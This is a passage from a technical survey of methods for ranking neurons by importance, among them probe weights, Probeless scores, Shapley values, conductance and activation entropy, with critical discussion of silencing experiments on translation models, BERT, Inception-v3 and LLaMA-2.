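The bottom 50 may include neurons that hardly do anything, so silencing a random 50 would probably do more harm. A fairer comparison is with two other rankings that use no labels, one by how much a neuron's activation varies and one by how far it lies from the mean. Both shared less than 10 percent of their top 50 neurons with the cross-model ranking, and silencing neurons in either order did less damage than following the cross-model order. The cross-model score therefore seems to capture more about a neuron's importance than how strongly it responds.

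It can also miss important neurons. If one model stores information in a single neuron and the others spread it over several, that neuron may have no close match. The score also takes the highest correlation and ignores strong negative ones, so a neuron whose counterpart has the opposite sign would score low too.

Several of the top neurons tracked a word's position in the sentence. The probe trained to predict position also ranked these neurons at the top. The two methods agree here, although only the probe uses labels.

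### Information the model encodes and information it uses

Dalvi and colleagues also silenced neurons in the translation model following the part-of-speech probe's ranking. This hurt translation less than starting from the top of the cross-model ranking, but more than starting from the bottom. Following the ranking from a probe for semantic tags did slightly more harm than following the part-of-speech ranking.

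A probe can predict a label from a neuron even if the model's output does not depend on that neuron. For example, a neuron might be active only for nouns but have zero weight on all its connections to the next layer. A probe could predict nouns perfectly from this neuron and would give it a large weight, but silencing it would not change the output. A neuron that does affect the output may also be missing from the top of the ranking because the probe gave the weight to another neuron with similar activations.

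The model may still use its part-of-speech neurons despite the BLEU result, because BLEU measures the whole translation and these neurons could affect only a few words per sentence. Dalvi and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which they could switch the output between present and past tense by changing neurons for verb tense. At least some neurons that encode a label therefore also affect the output.

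A silencing test is clearer when it measures the property used to rank the neurons. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) ranked neurons in the language model Llama-3-8B for four parts of speech, using gradients instead of probe weights. They then counted how often silencing the top-ranked neurons changed the next word's part of speech, compared with silencing random neurons. If the model uses the top-ranked noun neurons to produce nouns, silencing them should replace nouns with other parts of speech, whether or not the text gets worse overall.

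### Two problems with probe weights

Absolute weights depend on the scale of the activations, so ranking neurons by weight can put them in the wrong order of importance. Suppose neuron X has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a weight of 5, while neuron Y has a standard deviation of 2 and a weight of 1. Ranking by weight puts X first, even though X typically moves the label's score by 0.5 and Y moves it by 2.

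The penalties have the opposite effect. A neuron with small activations needs a large weight to have much effect, but both penalties discourage large weights, so the probe may not use that neuron. Dividing each activation by its standard deviation before training removes both distortions. The problem is less severe in the recurrent networks of Dalvi and colleagues, whose activations lie between −1 and 1. The activations passed between layers in modern language models have no such limit.

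Activation scale could also affect which layers the selected neurons come from. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that neurons chosen by an L1 probe for grammatical sentences came from many layers, with a high concentration in the last. If activations are larger in the last layer, the L1 penalty would lead to more neurons being selected from it, even if earlier layers held the same information, unless the activations were first put on a common scale.

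The other problem comes from the softmax function, which depends only on differences between the labels' scores. Suppose a neuron has weights of (2, 0, 0) for three labels. Changing them to (0, −2, −2) lowers every label's score by twice the neuron's activation, so the probabilities stay the same. But the neuron, which ranked high for label 1 and at the bottom for labels 2 and 3, now ranks at the bottom for label 1 and high for the other two.

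Both versions predict equally well, so the penalty determines which one training selects. There are infinitely many such versions, because adding the same number to all three weights doesn't change the predictions. The table shows the penalty for four of them.

| Weights | Sum of absolute weights (L1) | Sum of squared weights (L2) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| (1.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 2.5 | 2.75 | 5.25 |
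| (1.33, −0.67, −0.67) | 2.67 | 2.67 | 5.33 |
| (0, −2, −2) | 4 | 8 | 12 |

L1 alone favours the first row, L2 alone favours the third, and giving them equal strength, as Dalvi and colleagues did, favours the second. In all three rows, the neuron matters most for label 1. But if a neuron supports two labels equally, with weights of (2, 2, 0), L1 changes the weights to (0, 0, −2). The neuron then disappears from the rankings of the two labels it supports and appears only in the ranking of the third.

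With two labels, the L2 penalty makes each neuron's weights equal and opposite, such as (1, −1). The two labels then have identical rankings, because sorting by absolute value ignores the sign. An experiment comparing the top neurons for positive and negative film reviews would find complete overlap for purely mathematical reasons.

Training a separate probe for each label against all the others avoids the ambiguity among several labels, but the sign of each weight is still worth keeping. One neuron in the translation model of Dalvi and colleagues was strongly positive for present-tense verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative for past-tense forms such as "misappropriated". A list of absolute weights would not show that this neuron distinguishes the two tenses.

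### Separating the probe from the ranking

Researchers often judge a ranking by giving a probe only the top k neurons and measuring its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov argued that this accuracy depends on the quality of the probe as well as the quality of the ranking, so a powerful probe given poorly chosen neurons may score higher than a weak probe given the best ones.

They tested this on multilingual BERT, with grammatical labels such as tense, number and gender. Their 156 test cases each combined a language, a type of label and one of three layers. They compared three rankings:

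- **Linear** uses the weights of a linear probe, averaged over labels as described above.
- **Gaussian** assumes that activations follow a bell curve and adds, one at a time, the neuron that most improves a probe based on that assumption.
- **Probeless** is the simpler ranking described earlier, which adds up the absolute differences between a neuron's mean activations for every pair of labels.

For example, a neuron with means of 1, 2 and 4 for three labels has a Probeless score of 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. This is a global score for all the labels. Like a probe weight, it depends on the scale of the activations, so doubling them doubles the score.

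Antverg and Belinkov then gave each of the two probes neurons from all three rankings, the same rankings reversed, and a random order. In almost half of the cases, as expected, the proper rankings did best, random order came in the middle and reversed rankings did worst. In the others, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random or even reversed neurons than the linear probe with its own top choices. In other cases the Gaussian probe failed and did worse than the linear probe, even when the linear probe used a reversed ranking.

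Part of the Gaussian probe's success came from memorisation. Antverg and Belinkov gave each word an arbitrary label, which a probe could learn only by memorising individual words, and compared accuracy on this task with accuracy on the real one. Beyond small numbers of neurons, the difference in accuracy was smaller for the Gaussian probe than for the linear probe, which suggests that the Gaussian probe had memorised more. Its ranking was still useful, since the linear probe did better with small sets of neurons from the Gaussian ranking than from its own, although its own ranking was better for larger sets.

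### Changing activations inside the model

Antverg and Belinkov next altered the top-ranked neurons in multilingual BERT and checked which words the model produced. Its input included the original word, so the unaltered model could usually reproduce it.

Silencing neurons by setting them to zero had little effect. In most cases, silencing about 400 of the 768 neurons in an early layer, or 200 to 300 in a middle or late layer, did not raise the error rate. When errors appeared, the model tended to produce common words such as "and", and later meaningless punctuation. No ranking was clearly better than the others, and silencing the lowest-ranked neurons sometimes worked better than silencing the highest-ranked.

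They had more success with shifting the activations towards the values typical of another label. To turn a present-tense verb into a past-tense one, they changed each selected neuron by

α × (mean activation for past − mean activation for present)

where α is larger for higher-ranked neurons. They counted a change as successful if the model produced the right word in the wrong form, such as "made" for "makes". For Spanish gender in an early layer, shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons produced the intended kind of error for 37 percent of words and some error for 49 percent. Silencing the same 50 neurons produced errors for 1 percent, none of them of the intended kind.

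In most cases, Probeless produced more of the intended errors than the other rankings and needed fewer neurons to do so. For Spanish number in the last layer, its rate of intended errors reached 40 percent with 80 neurons, compared with 23 percent with 150 neurons from the linear ranking and 16 percent with 140 from the Gaussian ranking. Probeless also caused more errors of other kinds, so the neurons it selected were not specific to the label.

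Antverg and Belinkov based their conclusion about which neurons the model uses on these results, but the comparison favours Probeless. The size of each shift depends on the difference between two mean activations, and Probeless selects the neurons with the largest differences. Its neurons therefore tend to shift further than those from the other rankings, and larger shifts would be expected to have more effect. A fairer test would shift every set of neurons by the same total amount.

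The shifts were also very large. For the highest-ranked neuron, α was 8. If its mean activation were 1 for present-tense verbs and 3 for past-tense verbs, a shift towards the past would raise it from about 1 to about 17. The experiment shows that these neurons can change the form of a word when pushed far outside their normal range, but it is weaker evidence about what they do at ordinary values.

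The advantage of Probeless was less clear in XLM-R, another multilingual model, even though the same bias was present. For English tense in a middle layer, using the linear ranking produced the intended error in 34 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent for Probeless. Probe rankings can therefore find neurons that affect the output, but the most effective ranking depends on the model.

### Agreement among six methods

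There is no list of correct neurons to check against, so *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* measures how far six methods agree on BERT and two related models. Three are linear probes, one with an L1 penalty, one with an L2 penalty and one with both. The fourth is the Gaussian method. The fifth is a version of Probeless that scores neurons for each label separately, by comparing a neuron's mean activation on words with that label to its mean on other words. The last, IoU, measures how much the words that strongly activate a neuron overlap with the words that have the label.

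The paper first shows why probe accuracy is a poor test of a neuron ranking. A probe using 100 randomly chosen BERT neurons could tell whether a word had a given part of speech with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 98 percent using the top 100 neurons from the best ranking method. With 30 neurons the gap was wider, at 81 against 95 percent, but random neurons still provided most of the accuracy above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

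The best methods shared more than 60 percent of their top neurons in some comparisons. In the first layer of BERT, Probeless shared 66 percent with the probe that used both L1 and L2 penalties and 55 percent with the L1 probe. Those two probes shared up to 64 percent with each other. Random sets overlapped by less than 3 percent. The L2 probe never shared more than 29 percent with another method, probably because it spreads weight over many similar neurons. The Gaussian method shared few top neurons with any other method.

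Agreement also varied by layer. The paper combines the methods' rankings into a consensus and scores each method from 0 to 1 by how much its ranking overlaps with that consensus. In BERT, the probe with both penalties fell from 0.54 in the middle layer to 0.39 in the last, while Probeless fell only from 0.55 to 0.52.

Probeless, which trains no classifier, selects many of the same neurons as the probes, so their selection is unlikely to be an accident of how one probe was trained. But two of the six methods are nearly the same probe, so nearly the same ranking is counted twice in the consensus. The paper acknowledges that a group of similar methods could distort the scores. All six methods also look for neurons that encode a label, so their agreement can't show that the model uses those neurons. The stability of a ranking from one sample to another can't show this either.

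### Silencing probe-ranked neurons in recent models

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) compared three neuron rankings on texts labelled with six emotions. They tested two language models, a GPT-2 fine-tuned on this task and a Llama-3.2-3B given only a few examples in its prompt. For each ranking, they silenced the top 30 percent of neurons in one late layer of the model and measured the loss of accuracy on the target label and on the other labels. The table gives the average loss in percentage points.

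| Ranking | GPT-2, target emotion | GPT-2, other emotions | Llama, target emotion | Llama, other emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | 5.2 | 1.8 | 17.7 | 16.9 |
| Probeless | 52.4 | 8.6 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| Mean absolute activation | 73.5 | 10.3 | 80.5 | 51.1 |

Silencing the neurons with the largest probe weights did the least damage in both models. In Llama, it also hurt performance on the other emotions almost as much as on the target emotion. This fits the distinction between information a model encodes and information it uses. The scale of the activations may also contribute, because a probe can give a large weight to a neuron with small activations, and setting such a neuron to zero barely changes the model. Ranking by mean absolute activation selects the neurons that zeroing changes most.

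The Probeless rows come closest to comparing global and label-specific sets. The paper's formula adds up differences over all pairs of labels, so it should select the same neurons whatever the target. If all emotions count equally, the average loss on the target must then equal the average loss on the others, as it does in Llama. In GPT-2 the two figures are 52.4 and 8.6, and the different numbers of texts per emotion seem unlikely to explain so large a gap. The GPT-2 ranking may therefore have been specific to each label in practice. Haider and colleagues do not include a global set built from probe weights, which would be needed to test Dalvi and colleagues' union ranking in a modern model.

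Silencing the Probeless neurons cut Llama's accuracy from 81.5 percent to about 6 percent, well below the 17 percent expected from guessing among six emotions. A model that had lost only its information about emotions should still score near 17 percent, so the silencing probably disrupted Llama's ability to answer at all.

The table also lacks a random control, which matters more as the sets of silenced neurons get larger. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ranks the units of language models by their involvement in grammatical agreement, such as subject-verb agreement. Silencing the top 0.5 percent of units had an average effect of 5.3 percent on a grammar test, compared with 1.0 percent for random units. Silencing the top 5 percent had an effect of 15.2 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for random units. Silencing a random 30 percent of a layer might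 do as much damage as silencing the 30 percent chosen by the GPT-2 probe ranking.

As with image classifiers, an overall score can hide the effect on a single label. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses principal component analysis to select neurons for semantic roles, such as the agent who performs an action. Themes, roughly the things acted upon, make up 56 percent of the test items and agents 21 percent, so the overall score mostly reflects themes. In the largest model, silencing the agent neurons raised the overall score from 5.4 to 11.2 percent. The increase could easily be noise, because the starting scores are so low and each model had only one training run.

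Some researchers now rank neurons by intervening on them directly, which avoids the gap between what a neuron encodes and what the model uses. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) note that most neuron rankings are still correlational. They rank neurons in medical language models by changing each neuron's outgoing weights. Each weight keeps its sign but takes the average size of the neuron's outgoing weights, so (3, −1, 2) becomes (2, −2, 2). A neuron's score is the resulting fall in the model's preference for the correct answer over the strongest wrong one. Because testing every neuron this way would take too long, they first use gradients to select 256 candidates per layer.

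Shreyas and colleagues ranked neurons on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, and confirmed the top ones on separate questions. This process selected between 38 and 66 neurons in each of six medically trained models. Replacing these neurons' activations with their means lowered accuracy on MedQA by 6 to 28 points, although the study did not silence random sets of the same size for comparison. The model with the largest loss, AlphaMed-8B, lost 28.4 points on MedQA but nothing on two other sets of medical questions, so its top neurons are apparently not important for medical questions in general.

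## Shapley rankings of image filters

Scoring neurons by silencing them one at a time can miss important ones. Suppose neurons A and B are duplicates, and either one is enough to secure 40 points of accuracy. Silencing just one of them doesn't reduce accuracy, because the other still works. A ranking by measured damage therefore puts both at the bottom, even though silencing them together lowers accuracy by 40 points.

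*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) ranked the filters of image classifiers with a score that accounts for such interactions. Lloyd Shapley proposed the score in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide a reward among players who earned it together. Here the players are filters and the reward is the network's performance.

### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value starts from a network with every neuron silenced and restores the neurons one by one. Each neuron gets credit for the accuracy gained when it returns. Its value is the average credit over all possible orders. For the duplicates there are two orders:

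| Order of return | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 40 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 40 |
| Average | 20 | 20 |

In general, the value of neuron i in a network of n neurons is

φ(i) = (1/n) × sum over S of [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where S runs over every set of neurons that leaves out i, V(S) is the performance when only the neurons in S are working, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S.

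The Shapley value is the only score that meets four conditions. The values of all neurons add up to the performance they jointly produce. A neuron that never makes a difference gets zero, and two neurons that always make the same difference get the same value. If one performance measure is the sum of two others, each neuron's value for it is the sum of its values for the other two.

When classes are equal in size, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so the last condition makes a neuron's global value the average of its class values. This averaging lowers the global score of a neuron that helps only one class, as it does with single-neuron drops.

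You can't tell from a Shapley value what kind of interaction produced it. If two neurons add nothing separately but 40 points together, each gets a value of 20, although silencing either one removes all 40 points. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* that individual values cannot show whether two neurons overlap.

The top k neurons by Shapley value also aren't necessarily the k neurons whose silencing does the most damage. Suppose the network contains the duplicates A and B, a neuron C that contributes 25 points independently, and a neuron D that contributes 10. The Shapley order is C, A, B, D, with A and B tied, while ranking neurons by the loss from silencing each one alone gives C, D, A, B. The table shows the points lost as more of the top-ranked neurons are silenced.

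| k | Shapley order | One-at-a-time order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | 35 |
| 3 | 65 | 35 |

At k = 2, the Shapley order includes only one of the two duplicate filters, and silencing it has little effect because the other still works. At k = 3, the order includes both, and the loss is far larger. Silencing A and B does the most damage of any pair, but neither order ranks them as the top two.

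Zheng and Raskutti (2026) similarly point out in *MinShap* that an input feature can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds nothing once all the others are present. They replace the average credit across orders with the smallest. That would give each duplicate zero, which is useful for finding neurons to discard but would again hide the network's dependence on the pair.

### Estimating the values

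Inception-v3, the main network that Ghorbani and Zou studied, has 17,216 filters before its output layer. Calculating one filter's Shapley value exactly would involve 2^17,215 sets of other filters, a number with more than 5,000 digits. So they estimated the values in three steps.

The first is sampling, in which they silence the filters one by one in a random order and record how much performance drops each time. Averaging a filter's drops over many random orders gives an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value, because removing filters in a random order is equivalent to restoring them in the reverse order. They silence a filter by fixing its output at its mean over a set of validation images, and never retrain the network.

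The second step, truncation, stops each run once the network has effectively failed and gives the remaining filters zero credit for that run. The paper lists the cut-off for Inception-v3 as 20 percent accuracy in one appendix and 10 percent in another. Removing about a tenth of the filters at random breaks the network, so each run needs to measure only the first 1,700 or so removals.

The early failure also means that the method detects duplicates less well in a large network than in the two-neuron example. Suppose a network works normally until a tenth of its filters are gone and then fails completely. If 40 points depend on one filter without a duplicate, its removal counts only when it falls in the first tenth of the order, so the filter gets about 4 points of credit on average. If the filter has a duplicate, its removal counts only when both are in the first tenth and the duplicate is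 removed first. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 / 2, or 0.5 percent, so the filter gets 0.2 points. A duplicated filter then scores a twentieth as much as a unique one, instead of half as much. Truncation isn't the cause, since the credits it skips are close to zero anyway. Interactions still affect the ranking, because most of the measured removals happen after the network has lost hundreds of other filters.

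The third step treats the search for the top filters as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best-paying slot machines without wasting many plays on the others. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each filter's value and continues to sample a filter only while that interval contains the current 100th-largest value. It therefore stops sampling filters that are clearly inside or outside the top 100.

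Ghorbani and Zou tested this step on SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters that they had trained to classify faces by gender. The step needed 8.7 percent of the samples that plain sampling required, and the values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988. That supports the ranking as a whole, but Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, found that methods that estimate all the values well are not always the best at finding the k highest. The overlap between the two methods' top-100 lists would be a more direct check of whether this step finds the top filters.

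### The global ranking

For the global ranking, Ghorbani and Zou measured accuracy on random batches of 128 images, drawn from half of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They used the other half for testing. Silencing the top 10 filters reduced accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, and silencing the top 20 reduced it to 8 percent. Silencing the top 30 left the network close to random guessing. Silencing 20 random filters made no difference to accuracy.

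Ten filters are 0.06 percent of the network, and the separate test images rule out the selection bias that affects some of the single-unit results. The random control is weaker than it looks, though, because 20 filters drawn from the whole network will include few from the early layers, which usually have fewer filters than later ones. The top 100 filters tend to be in those early layers, where they respond to simple features such as vertical stripes or black and white. Drawing the random filters from the same layers as the top 20 would show whether the top 20 are unusual even among early filters.

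The network also needs far more than its top 30 filters, since it fails when it loses a random tenth of all its filters. The experiment shows that a small set is necessary for normal performance, but gives little evidence of how much the other 17,000 contribute together.

### Class rankings without the global top 20 percent

Ghorbani and Zou ranked filters for one class by replacing overall accuracy with the share of that class's images that the network recognised. They report results for the classes carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell. Silencing the top 40 filters for a class largely removed the network's ability to recognise it, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. Recognition of the class fell further when filters were chosen by Shapley value than when they were chosen by the size of their weights, the strength of their response, or the drop in performance from silencing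 each one alone.

Some of the top filters have plausible roles. One filter for zebras responds to diagonal stripes. One for dumbbells responds to their shape, and another responds to people with visible arms, presumably because dumbbells often appear in photographs with people.

The clean separation between the class and the rest is partly a result of how the filters were selected. Before choosing the top filters for a class, Ghorbani and Zou excluded the 20 percent of filters (about 3,440) that contributed most to overall accuracy. This removed the filters whose loss would most reduce accuracy on other classes, and perhaps some that matter a great deal for recognizing carousels or zebras. The exclusion probably also contributed to class-specific filters being more common in deeper layers, because many of the top global filters are in early layers.

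Exclusion doesn't fully explain the results, because it could not ensure that the remaining filters would include 40 whose removal nearly eliminates recognition of a class, or that silencing all 40 would be harmless to other classes. Bau and colleagues also found a large loss of accuracy on a class with little loss overall, and they excluded no units, although they worked only in the last convolutional layer. The Inception-v3 results don't include the effect of silencing the top filters in class rankings made without the exclusion, or the number of filters those rankings share with the global top 40.

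Overall accuracy would hardly change even if silencing the police-van filters also made the network unable to recognise a few other vehicles, so accuracy on the classes most similar to police vans would be a better test of damage to other classes.

Language model researchers use the same kind of exclusion. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) lists the most influential 0.5 percent of neurons for each of seven tasks, then removes those that appear on all seven lists. This filter is milder because it keeps neurons that are important to six of the tasks, but in some models it was enough to recover task-specific neurons.

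### Comparison with conductance

The main rival in these experiments was conductance, a gradient method introduced by Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*. It follows the network's output as the input changes gradually from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image. At each small step it multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation, and then adds up the products:

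conductance of y = integral from 0 to 1 of (∂F/∂y) × (dy/dα) dα

where F is the output, y is the neuron's activation, and α is the position along the path. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that this is equivalent to applying an existing method for input features, integrated gradients, to a hidden layer.

Conductance follows the whole path, so it can detect a neuron whose effect has leveled off. Suppose the output rises with the neuron's activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the activation ends at 2, the slope there is zero. A score based only on that final slope would miss the neuron, but conductance includes the earlier rise.

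Conductance can also divide credit between duplicate neurons. If the output is 40 × min(A + B, 1) and both activations rise together from 0 to 1, the output stops rising halfway along the path. Each neuron's conductance is then 20, the same as its Shapley value. The methods differ more clearly in the totals they divide. For a given image, the conductances within each layer add up to the full change in the output, so every layer has the same total, however many filters it has. Shapley values divide a single total, which can be accuracy, among the filters of all layers.

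In the global test, Ghorbani and Zou had to silence about twice as many filters to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing when they followed the conductance ranking instead of the Shapley ranking. For carousels, silencing the top 10 and 20 Shapley filters reduced class accuracy to 20 and 8 percent, compared with 64 and 40 percent for the conductance ranking. There were only 25 test images of carousels, so the Shapley figures represent 5 and 2 correct answers, and the conductance figures 16 and 10. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but they come from one class. The NeurIPS *Meta Review* (2020) of the paper noted that more comparisons with other methods would help.

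The comparison also favours the Shapley ranking, because the test measures the quantity that the ranking is based on. Conductance ranks filters by their contribution to a label's score, and a filter can add a lot to that score for an image that the network would classify correctly without it. On a cluster of 100 machines, computing the Shapley values took 21 hours and computing conductance took 19.

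Conductance was more effective at its original task of explaining individual predictions. Dhamdhere and colleagues ranked the filters of an earlier Inception network separately for each of 100 images. Silencing 3.7 filters was enough on average to change the network's prediction, and only three images needed more than 10. However, even a small effect could change a prediction if the correct label was only slightly ahead of the next one.

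### Filters that help an attack

Ghorbani and Zou also ranked the filters of Inception-v3 by how much they helped an adversarial attack. The attack changed each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, to make the network choose a particular wrong class picked at random. The performance measure was

V = success rate of the attack − accuracy on unaltered images

Silencing the top 16 filters reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100 percent to 0.1 percent, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74 to 67 percent. Ranking the filters by conductance instead required silencing 20 of them for the same protection, and accuracy fell to 53.2 percent.

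A new attack designed for the modified network still worked, while attacks designed for other networks became 37 percent less successful on average. The 16 filters were therefore important to one set of attacks, but removing them left the network generally vulnerable to small changes in its input.

The vulnerability and accuracy rankings had a rank correlation of only 0.3, partly because of the formula for V. Shapley values are additive, so each filter's vulnerability value is its value for attack success minus its value for accuracy, and subtracting the accuracy value lowers the correlation. The filters that serve the attack may therefore overlap more with those that serve accuracy than one would infer from the 0.3 correlation.

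Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to infer one kind of brittleness from another. The attack succeeded almost every time on the intact network. Silencing 16 filters, which would count as damage in any test of accuracy, made the network more resistant to that attack. A curve of accuracy against the number of filters removed could not have predicted either result.

Silencing filters can also improve accuracy for a particular group. The SqueezeNet gender classifier was right for only 54.7 percent of Black women in PPB, a set of face photographs balanced by gender and race. Ghorbani and Zou ranked its filters by their contribution to accuracy on half of these photographs and silenced those with the most negative contributions. On the other half, accuracy for Black women rose to 81.9 percent, and average accuracy rose from 84.9 to 91.7 percent. Accuracy on the classifier's original test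 set fell only slightly.

### Training with dropout

To see whether training could reduce the dependence on a few filters, Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with a dropout rate of one half. Its accuracy was 95.0 percent, compared with 98.0 percent for the original. Its Shapley values were closer to zero, and removing almost half of its filters, starting with the lowest-ranked, had little effect. Removing the highest-ranked filters also harmed it less than it harmed the original.

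But silencing the top 30 filters, 1 percent of the total, still destroyed the network's performance, even though it had learned to work with a random half of its filters missing. Redundancy that protects a network against random losses may therefore not protect it against the deliberate removal of its most important filters. The evidence comes from one network of each kind, so the difference between them could be larger or smaller in another training run.

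### Shapley rankings since 2025

Dixit and colleagues calculated Shapley values for neurons in networks that classify handwritten digits, for overall accuracy and for each digit. They trained networks with 200 hidden neurons under an L1 penalty on the weights, an L2 penalty, or neither, and repeated the training ten times for each. Silencing the top 40 neurons reduced the penalised networks to chance accuracy but left the unpenalised ones at 50 percent.

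The penalised networks also performed just as well when Dixit and colleagues silenced the other 160 neurons. They effectively had at most 40 working neurons, so the collapse shows how few they used. The penalty changed how far the global and class rankings overlapped. With L1, a few neurons contributed to many digits at once, whereas contributions in the unpenalised networks were more even, and some neurons helped with certain digits while harming others.

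Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, used the same sampling, truncation and bandit steps to rank the filters of a ResNet-18 for each of a series of tasks. They froze the top filters instead of silencing them, so that training on later tasks could not overwrite what the network had learned. On ImageNet split into ten tasks, their method reached 41.3 percent accuracy, against 38.4 percent for the next best method that stored no old data. Another table in the paper gives their result as 39.4 percent, which would reduce the gap to one percentage point.

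Vahedifar and colleagues also removed increasing shares of their network's weights after training it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Its accuracy stayed at about 50 percent until 30 percent of the weights were gone, and collapsed when 40 percent were gone. The accuracy of a network trained with an older method declined gradually from 12.9 to 8.5 percent. They interpret a sudden collapse as a sign that a network uses its capacity efficiently. The gradual decline isn't evidence in favor of the older method, since that network had little accuracy to lose.

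*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* still identifies critical neurons by silencing them one at a time, so it would miss a pair of duplicates. *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025) applies Shapley values to neurons in Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, but only within one layer at a time.

Recent Shapley rankings of language models often score parts larger than neurons. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) scores whole layers. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses an approximation based on pairs to score TinyLlama's 704 attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Dixit and colleagues ranked the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, blocks of neurons that the model switches on selectively. Silencing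 the top 40 experts for arithmetic reduced the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 65 percent to zero, while silencing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered it by 14 percent.

That calculation took almost nine days on one graphics processor. Gemma 3 4B has 1,360 times as many feed-forward neurons as Mixtral has experts, which helps to explain why researchers rarely apply the method to every neuron of a language model. Researchers can study interactions with less computation by testing pairs of neurons. *Hedonic Neurons* (2025) compares the effect of silencing two neurons together with the sum of their separate effects. The joint loss exceeds that sum by 40 points for the duplicates and falls 40 points short of it for two neurons that are useful only together, so the test distinguishes two cases that have the same Shapley value.

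## Class rankings from activation statistics in audio and language models

Activation statistics take far less computation than Shapley values. A researcher runs labelled examples through the model once, records when each neuron is active, and uses that record to rank every neuron for every class. The researcher silences neurons only to test the ranking, so the method works even for models with millions of neurons. Many recent class rankings use a score that Tang, Luo and colleagues devised in *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) to find neurons that serve a particular language.

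### Activation-probability entropy

The score depends on how often a neuron fires, meaning that its activation is above zero. For each class k, the firing rate p(k) is the share of that class's examples on which the neuron fires. Dividing each rate by the sum of the rates over all classes gives shares q(k) that add up to 1. The score is the entropy of these shares:

H = −(sum over k of q(k) × ln q(k))

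Entropy is low when one or a few classes account for most of the firing. It depends on how the firing is spread across every class, whereas the class selectivity index compares one class with all the others combined. The table gives the entropy of five neurons in a model with three classes.

| Neuron | Rate, class 1 | Rate, class 2 | Rate, class 3 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
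| Q | 0.009 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.39 |
| R | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| S | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.08 |
| T | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.10 |

Neuron Q fires a hundred times less often than P but in the same proportions, so it gets the same score. It does not fire on more than 99 percent of the examples in class 1, so setting it to zero on those examples changes nothing. Tang and colleagues therefore added an activity filter. A neuron counts as specific to a language only if its firing rate for that language exceeds the 95th percentile of all firing rates, which was 0.515 in the largest model they studied. Of the neurons that pass, they select those with the lowest entropy, up to 1 percent of the network.

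Neuron R responds to two classes, and neurons like it easily make the list of class-specific neurons because their entropy is low. With seven classes, the maximum entropy is 1.95, but a neuron that fires equally often for two classes and never for the others scores only 0.69. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that such neurons still count as specific to each of the languages that share them. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) also requires one language to dominate.

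Neuron S's firing rate is 30 points higher for class 1 than for the others, yet its entropy is close to the maximum. Entropy depends on the ratio between firing rates, not their difference, so it can miss neurons that fire often and matter to a class. It also doesn't account for how strongly a neuron activates. A neuron that always fires, with an activation of 10 for one class and 1 for the rest, would score the same as T.

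A rule that takes the lowest 1 percent will always return some neurons, even from a network with random weights. Finding class-specific neurons this way is therefore no evidence that a model has specialised; the evidence has to come from silencing them.

### Language-specific neurons

Tang and colleagues ran 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages through LLaMA-2 70B, a language model with 2.29 million feed-forward neurons. They selected about 23,000 of these neurons, with 836 for English and between 4,980 and 6,154 for each of the other languages. The counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527 because some neurons were selected for more than one language, and the average is about one and a half languages per selected neuron.

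Silencing one language's neurons raised perplexity mostly for that language, in LLaMA-2 and four other model families. When Tang and colleagues computed the entropy from mean activations instead of firing rates, silencing the selected neurons also disturbed other languages.

They then had LLaMA-2 70B answer questions in each language, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the average grades for four of the languages.

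| Neurons silenced | Chinese | French | Spanish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

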